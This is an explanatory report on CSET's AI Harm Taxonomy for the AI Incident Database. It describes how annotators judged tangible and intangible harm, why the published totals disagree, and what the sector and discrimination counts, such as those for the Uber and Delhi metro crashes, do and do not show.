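# AI Incident Database incidents by harm type under CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy

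## The AI Incident Database and CSET's annotation project

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly caused harm or came close to it. Examples on its *About* page include an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed part of the collection by hand and recorded for each entry what kind of harm had occurred, in which sector and to whom. They named their coding scheme the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID, and figures on incidents by harm type under that taxonomy come from this work.

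Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, launched the database in November 2020, taking the idea from older fields. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page, commercial aviation owes much of its safety to a shared archive of past accidents and near-accidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) also names as a precedent the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, a catalogue that gives each known software flaw a standard identifier. The AI Incident Database is likewise meant to make repeat failures less likely.

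The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, maintains the database. McGregor is its executive director, and Daniel Atherton is its lead incident editor. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, provides engineers and became a formal partner in February 2024. The board announced the partnership in the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024).

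### What counts as an incident

The editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how they apply these terms. "Alleged" means that editors record what public sources claim, without ruling on whether every claim is true. A system is "implicated" under a but-for test if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only cause or have malfunctioned, so fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly still counts as an incident.

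A near harm is an event that something outside the system stopped before it did harm. One example is a bank employee interrupting a transfer that a customer was talked into with a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because its built-in safeguard worked. The threshold for severity is low, so the database can include an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a lawyer later had to correct, but it excludes a chatbot outage that merely annoys thousands of users.

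Many submissions to the database did not describe an event. By December 2022 the review queue had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet hurt anyone, such as research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image classifiers. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) created a separate class for these reports, the "issue", in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. CSET's term "harm issue" has a slightly different meaning, which is harm that could plausibly occur later, and CSET's annotators could apply it to an entry on the incident list.

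The current editorial guide is a second version, dated October 2026, more than two years after CSET's annotators stopped work. Its detailed rules may therefore not reflect how editors decided hard cases in 2022 or 2023, though the core definition has hardly changed since then.

### From news story to entry

Anyone can submit a report by filling in a form with a source document's web address, title, author, publication date and full text, plus the number of the existing incident it belongs to, if any. An editor checks that the source describes a specific event, that the AI system passes the but-for test, that the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience and that the event is not already in the database. The editor then opens a new numbered incident and fills in a title, a date, a neutral description of about 500 characters, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties.

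Editors also look for incidents themselves, and most entries seem to come from their searches. The leaderboard on the AI Incident Database's site lists Atherton with 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters follow with 156, and Khoa Lam, who has also served as a data editor, with 93.

Atherton and McGregor prefer to base an entry on a primary document such as a court filing or a recall report, and after that on an independent report with clear sourcing. In practice the press supplies most of the material. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) found in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that articles in English made up more than 99 per cent of all reports in March 2023. The entries on the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed the usual mix of sources in September 2026. One was based on an Australian broadcaster's story about an AI scribe that added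 false drug use to a patient's medical record, and another on a Californian prosecutor's press release about a police officer who tracked a woman through licence-plate readers. An event is very unlikely to enter the database unless a journalist, court or agency has made it public.

### Incidents and reports

In the AI Incident Database, a report is one source document, and an incident is the editors' summary of what happened, with one or more reports attached. When a second newspaper covers the same event, or a victim sues over it, the new document becomes another report under the existing incident, so the number of incidents does not change. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident, according to figures from the MIT AI Incident Tracker that appear in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

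The rule does not keep incident counts from understating harm, because one incident can cover a great deal of it. Hoffmann and Frase cite Incident 3, which covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Incident 101 is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials relied on a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues use the Dutch case to show how hard it is to draw a boundary around an incident. It is unclear when the algorithm began to play a part in the decisions, and the harm has no obvious end, since families fell into debt and many children went into foster care. An editor could justify a single entry for the whole affair or one for every family.

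Editors sometimes have to record several crashes as one incident because the sources group them together and give no way to tell them apart. Paeth and colleagues cite the example of Incident 711, which records a US regulator's new investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Hoffmann (2025) therefore warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the database contains more separate harm events than incident numbers.

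To handle repetition, editors can classify an event as a "variant" of a known incident when the same system did similar harm for similar reasons. For a coordinated campaign, the 2026 guide lets them keep one entry for the whole operation and another for a single episode within it, so the same event can appear under two incident numbers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. CSET's annotators used the entries as they were, so a single entry covering the loss of two airliners would count the same as an entry covering a scraped knee.

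### Why CSET classified the entries, and who did the work

Readers can search entries like these, but someone has to code them before they can be counted by type of harm. The database's editors leave that job to contributors. They host several classification schemes because they assume reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Under the terms in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, each contributor is responsible for its own scheme. Besides CSET's taxonomy, the database hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which sorts incidents by technical cause.

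CSET meant the first edition of its taxonomy to inform policymakers about the impacts of AI, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). For the second edition, Hoffmann and Frase's main goal was to extract details of harm to help identify, track and mitigate risks. They expected patterns in the data to help policymakers set priorities for regulation and enforcement.

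CSET also had close ties to the database it was classifying. Zachary Arnold of CSET contributed to the first incident criteria, and he, Helen Toner and three colleagues collected a large number of candidate incidents. Toner now has a non-voting emeritus seat on the Collaborative's board, and Heather Frase, who has since left CSET, is a voting member. The annotators could draw on people who knew the material well, but one institution influenced both what entered the collection and how the harm was labelled.

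Arnold and Toner worked on the first edition, CSETv0, which dates from 2021 and covers 100 incidents. Its annotators rated overall severity on a five-step scale from negligible to critical and noted the type of harm, the probable intent and many other details. They also recorded whether harm had occurred or had only come close. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 41 incidents with harm caused, 15 near misses and 44 marked unclear or unknown. Because so many cases are unresolved, these records cannot be used to determine how often AI caused harm.

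The second edition, CSETv1, had a larger team. Frase, who led CSET's research on AI assessment, and Mia Hoffmann, a research fellow, wrote the paper that sets out its concepts. They credit Mina Narayanan as instrumental in the early development and annotation, and thank five annotators: Ankushi Mitra, Yu-Jie (Grace) Liao, Manda Xie, Reid Benjamin and Reut Medalion. Mitra, Liao, Hoffmann, Narayanan and Frase wrote the annotation guide, which gives the detailed rules.

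CSET developed and applied this edition from June 2022 to June 2024, according to its public repository. The paper came out in July 2023. In it, Hoffmann and Frase describe refining their definitions during a year of annotating about 100 incidents. CSET has since discontinued the annotation. It gives no reason in the repository, though the team still takes questions about the taxonomy.

### How many incidents CSET annotated

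Three totals for the second edition are in circulation, and they do not agree.

| Source | Incidents annotated under CSETv1 |
|---|---|
| Paeth and colleagues, 2024 | 214 |
| Hoffmann, October 2025 | "more than 200" |
| CSET's repository | "nearly 300" |

The first two are compatible with each other, but not with the third. Paeth and colleagues, including Frase, retrieved the incidents they cite in August 2024, two months after annotation had ended, so a later batch of annotations cannot explain the difference.

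The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give no overall number, but the sector labels for all annotated incidents, which add up to 268, allow a rough check. One incident can have several labels, and annotators had an "unclear" option for the rest, so the chart should cover at most 268 incidents and probably fewer. This is more consistent with 214 than with nearly 300.

The larger figure may include unpublished work. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and peer review and random quality checks followed. The AI Incident Database also holds separate classification sets for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. This explanation is a guess, and no published source reconciles the totals. The exact figure of 214 is the safest to use. It is less than 29 per cent of the more than 750 incidents in the database at the time, and CSET did not choose its sample at random.

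### The framework and the taxonomy made from it

The CSET AI Harm Framework is a general template that any organisation can apply to any source of incident data. It requires four elements for a case of AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Users supply most of the definitions themselves. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID is a version of the framework that Hoffmann, Frase and their colleagues built for this database, and all of the CSETv1 counts come from it.

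| Component | General framework | Taxonomy for AIID (CSETv1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Each user supplies a definition | Machine learning and other contemporary techniques; excludes rule-based and statistical algorithms |
| Harmed entity | A person, place or thing; each user decides how specific | Potentially identifiable for tangible harm; a group with a shared characteristic is enough for intangible harm |
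| Tangible harm | Suggested types, open to additions | The same types, with set boundaries |
| Intangible harm | Suggested types, open to additions | Three "special interest" types: detrimental content, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms |
| Has harm occurred? | Harm event or harm issue | Adds the near-miss for tangible harm; draws no such line for intangible harm |

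Several of these choices follow from the source material. Hoffmann and Frase dropped the distinction between actual and potential intangible harm partly because the reports in the database often lack the detail needed to make it. They left severity to future versions of the framework, although CSETv0 had tried to rate it.

The definition of AI has the most visible effect, because it can disqualify an entry altogether. One incident concerns a formula for estimating kidney function that doctors had used for decades. It contained a multiplier for race, which understated the risk to African-American patients. Hoffmann and Frase accept that the formula is directly linked to harm, but it is not AI under their taxonomy, so the case is not AI harm. An organisation that wanted to study algorithms in general could build on the same framework and count the case. The AI Incident Database therefore charts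 CSET's results twice, once for all annotated incidents and once for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of harm from each incident in the database across 13 categories. Ten of these derive from CSET's taxonomy, according to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page. The ratings cover far more incidents than CSET's annotators did, but they are separate judgements made by a different method.

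## How annotators decide whether an incident involved tangible harm

To classify an incident under CSETv1, an annotator reads the reports attached to it and fills in a form with several dozen fields, which are listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. The annotator starts with the setting of the incident, then answers four questions: whether tangible harm occurred, whether an AI system was involved, whether the technology's behaviour led to the harm, and whether the harm fell on a specific, identifiable entity. The annotator then combines the answers into one judgement, the AI tangible harm level.

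These four questions match the four elements of AI harm in CSET's framework. An incident must have all four elements to count as AI harm, regardless of how serious the damage is.

### The setting of the incident

Annotators begin with eight "domain questions". The AI Incident Database charts the results and, beside the charts, gives CSET's reasons for asking seven of the questions.

| Domain question | Why it bears on harm |
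|---|---|
| Can the system act on physical objects? | Damage and injury are more likely |
| Did the incident occur in the entertainment industry? | Physical harm is less likely, and audiences expect less truthfulness |
| Was it about a report, test or study of data? | Flawed data may never cause harm, because developers can correct for it |
| Had anyone deployed the system or sold it to users? | No reason given |
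| Did developers, producers or researchers test it in controlled conditions? | People and property are less exposed |
| Did they test it in operational conditions? | The test comes closer to real use |
| Did users test it in controlled conditions? | Users may know the system less well than its makers |
| Did users test it in operational conditions? | The risk is typically higher |

Unlike a car or a robot, a system that only informs, predicts or recommends cannot act on physical objects. A faulty diagnostic tool therefore gets a "no" on the question about physical objects, even though it can lead to injury. After answering all eight questions, the annotator judges whether one could expect harm in such a domain, which does not settle whether harm occurred.

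According to Paeth and colleagues, the domain questions also focused annotators on essential details and reduced the variation between them, though they did not remove it. Under the published definition for developers' tests in operational conditions, annotators should answer both "yes" and "no" if the test took place in controlled conditions. The definition for users' tests in controlled conditions has a similar contradiction. These look like copying errors and probably matter little for the harm counts, since annotators judge the harm itself in separate fields.

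### Whether tangible harm occurred

Tangible harm is material, so a third party can watch it happen or verify it afterwards. A broken arm qualifies, but a child's distress at a violent video does not, because an observer can see the child's tears but not the distress. Hoffmann and Frase set the boundaries of each category as follows.

| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| Physical health or safety | Death, a shortened lifespan or any injury, even scraped skin |
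| Financial loss | Inability to keep, have or get something monetary |
| Property | Physical damage to objects |
| Infrastructure | Destruction, diminished capability or reduced effectiveness |
| Natural environment | Physical damage, most likely pollution |

Tangible harm has no minimum severity, so if one person loses a limb and another scrapes an elbow, the annotator records two injuries. Deaths go in a separate field. Financial loss includes being unable to get money as well as having it stolen, so it covers someone who wrongly fails to receive a welfare payment.

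A harm is either tangible or intangible, but an incident can include both. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the debts were a tangible harm, and the system's use of a second nationality as a sign of risk was an intangible one. Intangible harm can also lead to tangible harm, for example when a victim has to pay for treatment for psychological harm.

To answer the question "Did tangible harm occur?", annotators record whether tangible harm occurred, was imminent or could plausibly occur later. They disregard whether AI was involved and whether anyone could identify the victim. The Boeing 737 Max crashes therefore count as tangible harm on this question even if an annotator decides the flight-control software was not AI.

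### Whether an AI system caused it, and to whom

Annotators next decide whether the incident involved an AI system. CSET defines AI as the ability of machines to learn and to perform functions that usually take human intelligence, such as reasoning or producing coherent language. The definition excludes rule-based, statistical, and theoretically derived algorithms, as well as traditional automation. It is hard to apply because news stories rarely explain how a system works. Annotators can choose "maybe" when they cannot tell AI from an automated or rule-based system.

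Annotators then consider whether the AI is directly linked to the harm. The AI's own behaviour must have contributed to the harm as part of what Hoffmann calls the "chain of harm", the series of events between deployment and outcome. The mere presence of a machine containing AI is not enough. As under the database editors' but-for test, the AI need not have failed or been the only cause, so incidents involving deliberate misuse or an operator's mistake can meet the requirement.

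CSET has published a stricter and a looser version of this test. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently. The annotation form requires only that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently, so an annotator who follows it literally could accept a weaker link than Hoffmann and Frase allow. Under either version, the annotator has to judge what would have happened otherwise, and Paeth and colleagues accept that this sometimes cannot be known.

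The last of the four questions is whether the harmed entity is specific and potentially identifiable, as tangible harm requires. The annotator does not need to know the entity's name, as long as someone could discover its identity. Hospital patients whom a diagnostic tool wrongly diagnosed with cancer would qualify, but a population that can only be described in general terms would not.

### The AI tangible harm level

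The annotator then uses these answers to decide whether the incident was an AI harm event, a near-miss or a harm issue, or involved no AI tangible harm. Annotators who cannot decide can mark the level "unclear" and explain why in a note.

Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the levels with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle:

- **Harm event:** the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian.
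- **Near-miss:** the car runs the light, and the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second.
- **Harm issue:** the car runs the light at an empty junction. Nobody was in danger, but the same failure could plausibly hurt someone later.

The technical fault is the same in all three versions, so the level reflects how an incident turned out and is little guide to how dangerous the system is. An incident counts as a near-miss only if randomness, luck or an unusual intervention was all that prevented the harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of an Uber in self-driving mode that ran a red light in 2016 and nearly hit another car. Other definitions of an AI incident set different boundaries, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that some exclude harm that never occurred. CSET's scheme also allows harm designations to change over time, as Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) note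 in *Not My Voice!*, their taxonomy of harms from speech generators.

The percentage of incidents counted as tangible harm depends on whether one uses the AI tangible harm level or the question of whether tangible harm occurred. Suppose annotators find that tangible harm occurred in 40 of 100 incidents, but find no AI system or no direct link in 10 of those 40. Tangible harm then occurred in 40 per cent of the incidents, but only 30 per cent were AI tangible harm events. Including near-misses and harm issues would raise the second figure. A percentage for "tangible harm" under CSETv1 is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which field it comes from and which levels it includes.

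### The separate track for intangible harm

Annotators assess special interest intangible harm separately, and the result does not depend on the tangible harm level. They record whether the incident:

- affected access to critical or public services, such as health care or voting
- violated human rights, civil liberties, civil rights or democratic norms
- disproportionately affected or targeted a minor
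- involved detrimental content, such as misinformation, hate speech, deepfakes or scam emails
- involved different treatment of people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability

Only rights violations, detrimental content and differential treatment are special interest harms in their own right. Minors have a separate field because US federal law protects only people above the age of 40 from age discrimination. For differential treatment, annotators need clear evidence that discrimination occurred and may not infer it from how they expect such a system to behave.

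The annotator then records whether there was a special interest intangible harm, again disregarding AI. Next, the annotator answers the same questions about the AI system and the direct link, but the test for entities is looser. The annotator only has to characterise the affected group, for instance as "Twitter users" or visitors to a park, and does not need to identify individuals. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of Google's AdSense, which showed advertisements for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names that suggested a Black person. Annotators do not divide intangible harm into events, near-misses and issues, so a "yes" can mean either that the harm occurred or that there was a risk of it.

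The remaining fields provide context and do not affect either judgement. They include the sector, the place and date, the type of data the system used, and whether its developers designed it to do harm. Annotators also choose one of three autonomy levels: the system acts without human oversight, acts while a human watches and can intervene, or only advises a human who decides.

### Three incidents tested against the four elements

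Hoffmann and Frase discuss three real incidents that show how much depends on the direct link and the definition of AI.

| | Uber crash, Arizona, 2018 | Metro crash, Delhi, 2017 | Kidney-function formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Elaine Herzberg | Delhi Metro Rail Corporation | Black patients |
| Harm | Death | Broken wall | Underestimated risk, less access to care |
| AI system? | Yes | Yes | No |
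| Direct link? | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI harm? | Yes | No | No |

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe. Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that US investigators' documents showed Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. Hoffmann and Frase find the direct link between the AI and the harm here because the AI was slow to recognise her as a pedestrian. The link holds even though a human also contributed, since the AI need not be the only cause. According to police reports collected under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4*, the safety driver was streaming a television show until about the time of the crash. The annotator marked special interest intangible harm "no", so this death counts only as tangible harm.

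Delhi metro staff moved a driverless train out of a workshop without testing its brakes, and it rolled back down a ramp into a boundary wall, according to Business Standard's *Driverless metro train rams into wall during trial run*. Nobody was hurt, but the physical damage to the wall counts as tangible harm. It does not count as AI harm, because the crash had nothing to do with the train's AI functions. One could also question whether the train used AI, since CSET excludes traditional automation, but Hoffmann and Frase accept that it did. CSET's first edition classed the crash as a "near miss", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 31*, but under the second edition, property damage is enough for a harm event in the general sense, even without an injury.

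The kidney formula in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 79* fails under CSET's framework only because it is not AI. The annotator wrote, "There is no AI," but still answered "yes" to special interest intangible harm because that field disregards AI involvement. The annotator also noted that the calculation had reduced Black patients' access to health care. A count of AI special interest intangible harm should exclude the formula, even though a count based on that field alone would include it. A machine-generated classification in the same entry, under a separate MIT taxonomy, lists "AI" as the main cause.

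### Quality control and disagreement

CSET warns that mistakes still happen despite the double annotation, peer review and random checks, and it asks readers to report them.

Hoffmann and Frase say that annotators identified death most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm than tangible harm. Their example of a hard case is a Scottish football club's AI camera, which repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Paeth and colleagues attribute part of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

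CSET does not appear to have published an agreement statistic for CSETv1, so there is no way to tell how large these differences were. Similar projects have measured agreement:

- *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents on five incidents with three coders. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports an average Jaccard index of 0.71, where 1 means that the coders chose identical tags. The largest disagreement was over harm, partly because two of the coders had much less background than the third.
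- A study of 1,331 incidents involving children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), measured agreement on a random sample of 150. It was acceptable for harm categories and moderate for flags marking the worst cases.

These results show that coders can reach reasonable agreement on harm, but they come from schemes other than CSETv1 and don't measure agreement under it.

### The case for separating tangible harm

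CSET separates tangible harm because people from different backgrounds agree on it more readily, which makes the data more consistent and easier to combine. The annotators' experience supports this, and *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It reports early results from Mylius's tool, which uses a language model to rate the severity of harm. In spot-checks, the tool's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20 per cent of incidents, and differences were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones. This evidence is indirect because it compares a model with people rather than people with one another.

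The argument is strongest for whether tangible harm occurred. It is weaker for the AI tangible harm level, because two annotators who agree that a car injured someone can still disagree about whether its software was AI or whether that software caused the crash. Those questions are as hard to answer for tangible harm as for intangible harm.

The main objection is that the easiest harms to verify may not be the most important. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that existing taxonomies can be narrow and often overlook the needs of the wider public. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that psychological harm and privacy violations matter, but limited the special interest harms to three types that were relatively frequent in the database, of interest to policymakers and easier to assess. Psychological,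 reputational and privacy harm therefore have no categories of their own in CSETv1.

Under CSETv1, deepfake pornography is not tangible harm unless the victim also suffers something like a loss of income. Hoffmann and Frase themselves call it AI harm and describe the damage as reputational and psychological. An annotator can record it as detrimental content, but that describes the material rather than what happened to the person in it. Hoffmann found dozens of incidents involving non-consensual intimate imagery in the database, and the victims were overwhelmingly women and girls.

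The MIT AI Risk Repository's later *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses Mylius's approach, fills some of these gaps. It rates privacy infringement and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the categories it took from CSET. The wider coverage probably makes the ratings somewhat less consistent, since psychological harm is a qualitative category and Mylius found more disagreement in categories of that kind.

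## What the annotated incidents show by harm type, sector and affected group

CSET does not appear to have published the number of CSETv1 incidents in which AI caused tangible harm, although its annotators recorded a tangible harm level for each incident and the numbers of people killed and injured. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the public summary of their work, has no charts on these fields, or on financial loss or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. It covers whether the system was AI, the sector, the basis of any differential treatment, the level of autonomy and the eight domain questions.

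CSET's papers do not break down the annotated incidents by harm type, sector or affected group. Hoffmann and Frase use individual incidents to illustrate their definitions, and Paeth and colleagues give only the total number annotated. Hoffmann later classified a random sample of 200 incidents, but by how the harm came about rather than by type of harm. She linked 89 of them to AI failures, a category that covers errors, malfunctions and bias, so it could include both a fatal crash and an offensive translation.

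Anyone who needs a count of tangible harm would have to make it from the individual records, which should be in the database's downloadable snapshots. Until someone publishes one, there is no good basis for quoting a percentage. The charts do support counts by sector and by basis of discrimination.

### Incidents by sector

The table gives sector counts as of August 2026 for all annotated incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm, which is broader than tangible harm. The ratio is the second count as a percentage of the first.

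| Sector of deployment | All annotated incidents | Meeting the AI harm definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Human health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
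| Public administration | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Administrative and support services | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Financial and insurance | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Accommodation and food service | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Manufacturing | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Defence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Real estate | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Other service activities | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 100% |
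| **Total labels** | **268** | **174** | **65%** |

The chart has no number for manufacturing incidents that meet the definition, which presumably means zero.

Information and communication has by far the most incidents of any sector. Most of the sector names match the United Nations' standard industrial classification, where this sector covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and computer services. The label describes where the AI system was used, not the victims or the kind of harm.

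The totals of 268 and 174 are numbers of labels, and an incident can have more than one. An incident involving a hospital's chatbot, for example, might be counted under both health and information and communication. Information and communication has 31 per cent of the labels, but its share of incidents depends on how many incidents the chart covers. Its 82 incidents are 38 per cent of the 214 that Paeth and colleagues report, or about 27 per cent of the "nearly 300" in CSET's repository. Transport's share is 13 per cent of the first total or 9 per cent of the second.

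The second column cannot be converted into shares of incidents because the page does not give the number of incidents that met the definition. That number is at most 174 if each incident has at least one label. The 65 per cent in the bottom row is a share of labels, which can differ from the share of incidents that were AI harm. If there were only two incidents, one with a single label that met the definition and one with three labels that did not, half of the incidents would be AI harm but only a quarter of the labels would meet the definition.

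The ratios for single sectors do not have this problem, since an incident can appear only once in each row. Annotators classified 14 of the 16 law enforcement incidents and 6 of the 15 education incidents as AI harm. An incident counts as AI harm only if it has all four elements of the definition. The Delhi metro crash, which had no direct link to the train's AI, is presumably one of the seven excluded transport incidents. The kidney-function formula, which is not AI under CSET's definition, is presumably one of the eight excluded health incidents.

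The page gives no reasons for the other differences. Education may have a low ratio because some of its incidents involved statistical grading formulas, which CSET does not count as AI. The definition also excludes traditional automation, which could explain why no manufacturing incident qualified. Both explanations are guesses that someone could check against the individual records.

A high ratio means that annotators usually found all four elements in the sector's incidents in CSET's sample, not that AI is especially dangerous in that sector. Many of the counts are also small. If annotators had accepted two more of the education incidents, that sector's ratio would have risen from 40 to 53 per cent.

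### Incidents by basis of differential treatment

The other chart with counts breaks down differential treatment by the characteristic it was based on. The page has no counts for the other two special interest intangible harms in CSETv1, detrimental content and violations of rights and democratic norms.

| Basis | All annotated incidents | Meeting the AI harm definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
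| Race | 43 | 37 | 86% |
| Sex | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Nation of origin, citizenship or immigrant status | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Disability | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Religion | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Sexual orientation or gender identity | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Financial means | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Age | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Geography | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Ideology | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| None | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Familial status or pregnancy | 1 | 1 | 100% |
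| **Total labels** | **139** | **115** | **83%** |

Race is the most common basis, with about twice as many incidents as sex. It accounts for 31 per cent of the labels and, if the chart covers 214 incidents, 20 per cent of all annotated incidents. The chart does not show which racial groups were worse off, or whether the incidents labelled "sex" disadvantaged women or men.

These figures also count labels rather than incidents, so a face recognition system that performs worst on Black women could count under both race and sex. Leaving out the two "none" labels, between 43 and 137 incidents have any basis recorded. The total is 43 if every other label belongs to an incident that also has the race label, and 137 if no incident has more than one label. That range is too wide for a useful estimate of how common discrimination was in the sample.

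It is also somewhat unclear how strong the evidence for each label had to be. The chart's question is on what basis there was differential treatment. The corresponding question on the annotation form, which the AI Incident Database reproduces on its *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, is on what basis harms were "potentially unevenly distributed". Only the form's separate yes-or-no question about discrimination requires clear evidence. Some of the 43 race labels may therefore reflect a possible disparity that the annotator did not consider proven.

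Here, 83 per cent of labels pass the AI harm test, compared with 65 per cent in the sector chart. This is probably because an annotator who names a basis has usually already found an affected group and a harm. The remaining questions are whether the system was AI and whether its behaviour led to the harm.

### What the AI harm column includes

The AI harm column can't serve as the missing count of tangible harm because it also includes other harms. None of the four elements in the definition beside the charts restricts the harm to injury, financial loss or physical damage, and Hoffmann and Frase count deepfake pornography as AI harm.

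The counts also suggest that the column covers more than tangible harm. Of the 43 incidents with a race label, 37 met the definition. If the column covered only tangible harm, all 37 would also have had to involve injury, financial loss or damage. That is possible, since a wrongful arrest can lead to someone losing a job, but it seems unlikely. Google's skewed advertisements for criminal-record checks, for example, were discriminatory but caused no obvious tangible harm.

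The column may also include incidents in which no harm occurred, because the definition requires only a harm issue. One of Hoffmann and Frase's examples is the "snow-blindness" of self-driving cars, whose sensors and models get worse at detecting lanes and obstacles in bad weather. Such an incident could be among the 21 in transport even if nobody was hurt.

The page does not specify which annotation fields determine whether an incident appears in the column, so it is not entirely clear how the database applied the definition. The safest description of the 174 labels is "sector labels on incidents meeting CSET's definition of AI harm". Calling them tangible-harm incidents would be wrong because they are labels rather than incidents, and because the definition also covers intangible harm.

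### People harmed in other ways

The differential treatment chart covers discrimination, so it leaves out most victims of other harms. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in Arizona, does not belong in it because nothing suggests that the car treated her differently because of a protected characteristic. A company that loses money to a voice-cloning scam does not belong in it either. A low count for a group therefore does not mean that AI rarely harmed its members.

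The charts page has no results for the field on minors. That field is separate from "age", so the eight incidents under "age" are not a count of harm to minors. The page also has no results for deaths or injuries, although the form asks for the number of people killed and the number injured.

Researchers outside CSET have tried to classify everyone who was harmed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, reviewed all 962 incidents in a copy of the database that they downloaded in March 2025. They read the editors' tags for harmed parties along with each incident's description, and developed eight groups as they went:

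- users of the AI system
- participants, who met the system while doing something else, such as applying for a job
- members of the public going about ordinary civic life
- prominent people, such as celebrities impersonated in deepfakes
- vulnerable individuals, harmed because of a protected characteristic
- employees, harmed while doing their work
- organisations
- nature

An incident can belong to several groups. Two of the researchers did the labelling and cross-checked each other's work for consistency.

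Only the "vulnerable individuals" group resembles CSET's differential treatment field, and only loosely, since Richards and colleagues include elderly people whom scammers targeted. Herzberg would count as a member of the public in their scheme. The scheme shows more fully who gets hurt, but it does not record whether the harm was tangible, and its results cannot be combined with CSET's shares because the incidents and definitions differ.

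The response to an incident may also depend on who was harmed. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that, where the law offers no support, organisations tend to receive more substantive responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a tagged response, so this finding rests on few cases.

### The first hundred incidents

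Published counts by harm type are available for the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, CSETv0. They come from the 100 incidents annotated under that edition, and the AI Incident Database lists the most common values for each field on its *CSETv0* page.

| Field | Incidents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | Harm caused 41, near miss 15, unclear 44 |
| Harm type | Social or political systems 19, psychological 18, physical health or safety 17, civil liberties 16, financial 12 |
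| Severity | Negligible 46, minor 19, moderate 12, severe 6, unclear 16 |
| Loss of life | Yes 8, no 92 |
| Sector | Information and communication 26, transport 13, arts and entertainment 13, public administration and defence 12, administrative and support services 7 |
| Basis of uneven harm | Race 23, sex 13, religion 7, national origin or immigrant status 6, age 5 |

The page's introduction describes the second edition of the taxonomy, so a reader looking for CSETv1 results could mistake the 17 physical harms for a CSETv1 figure.

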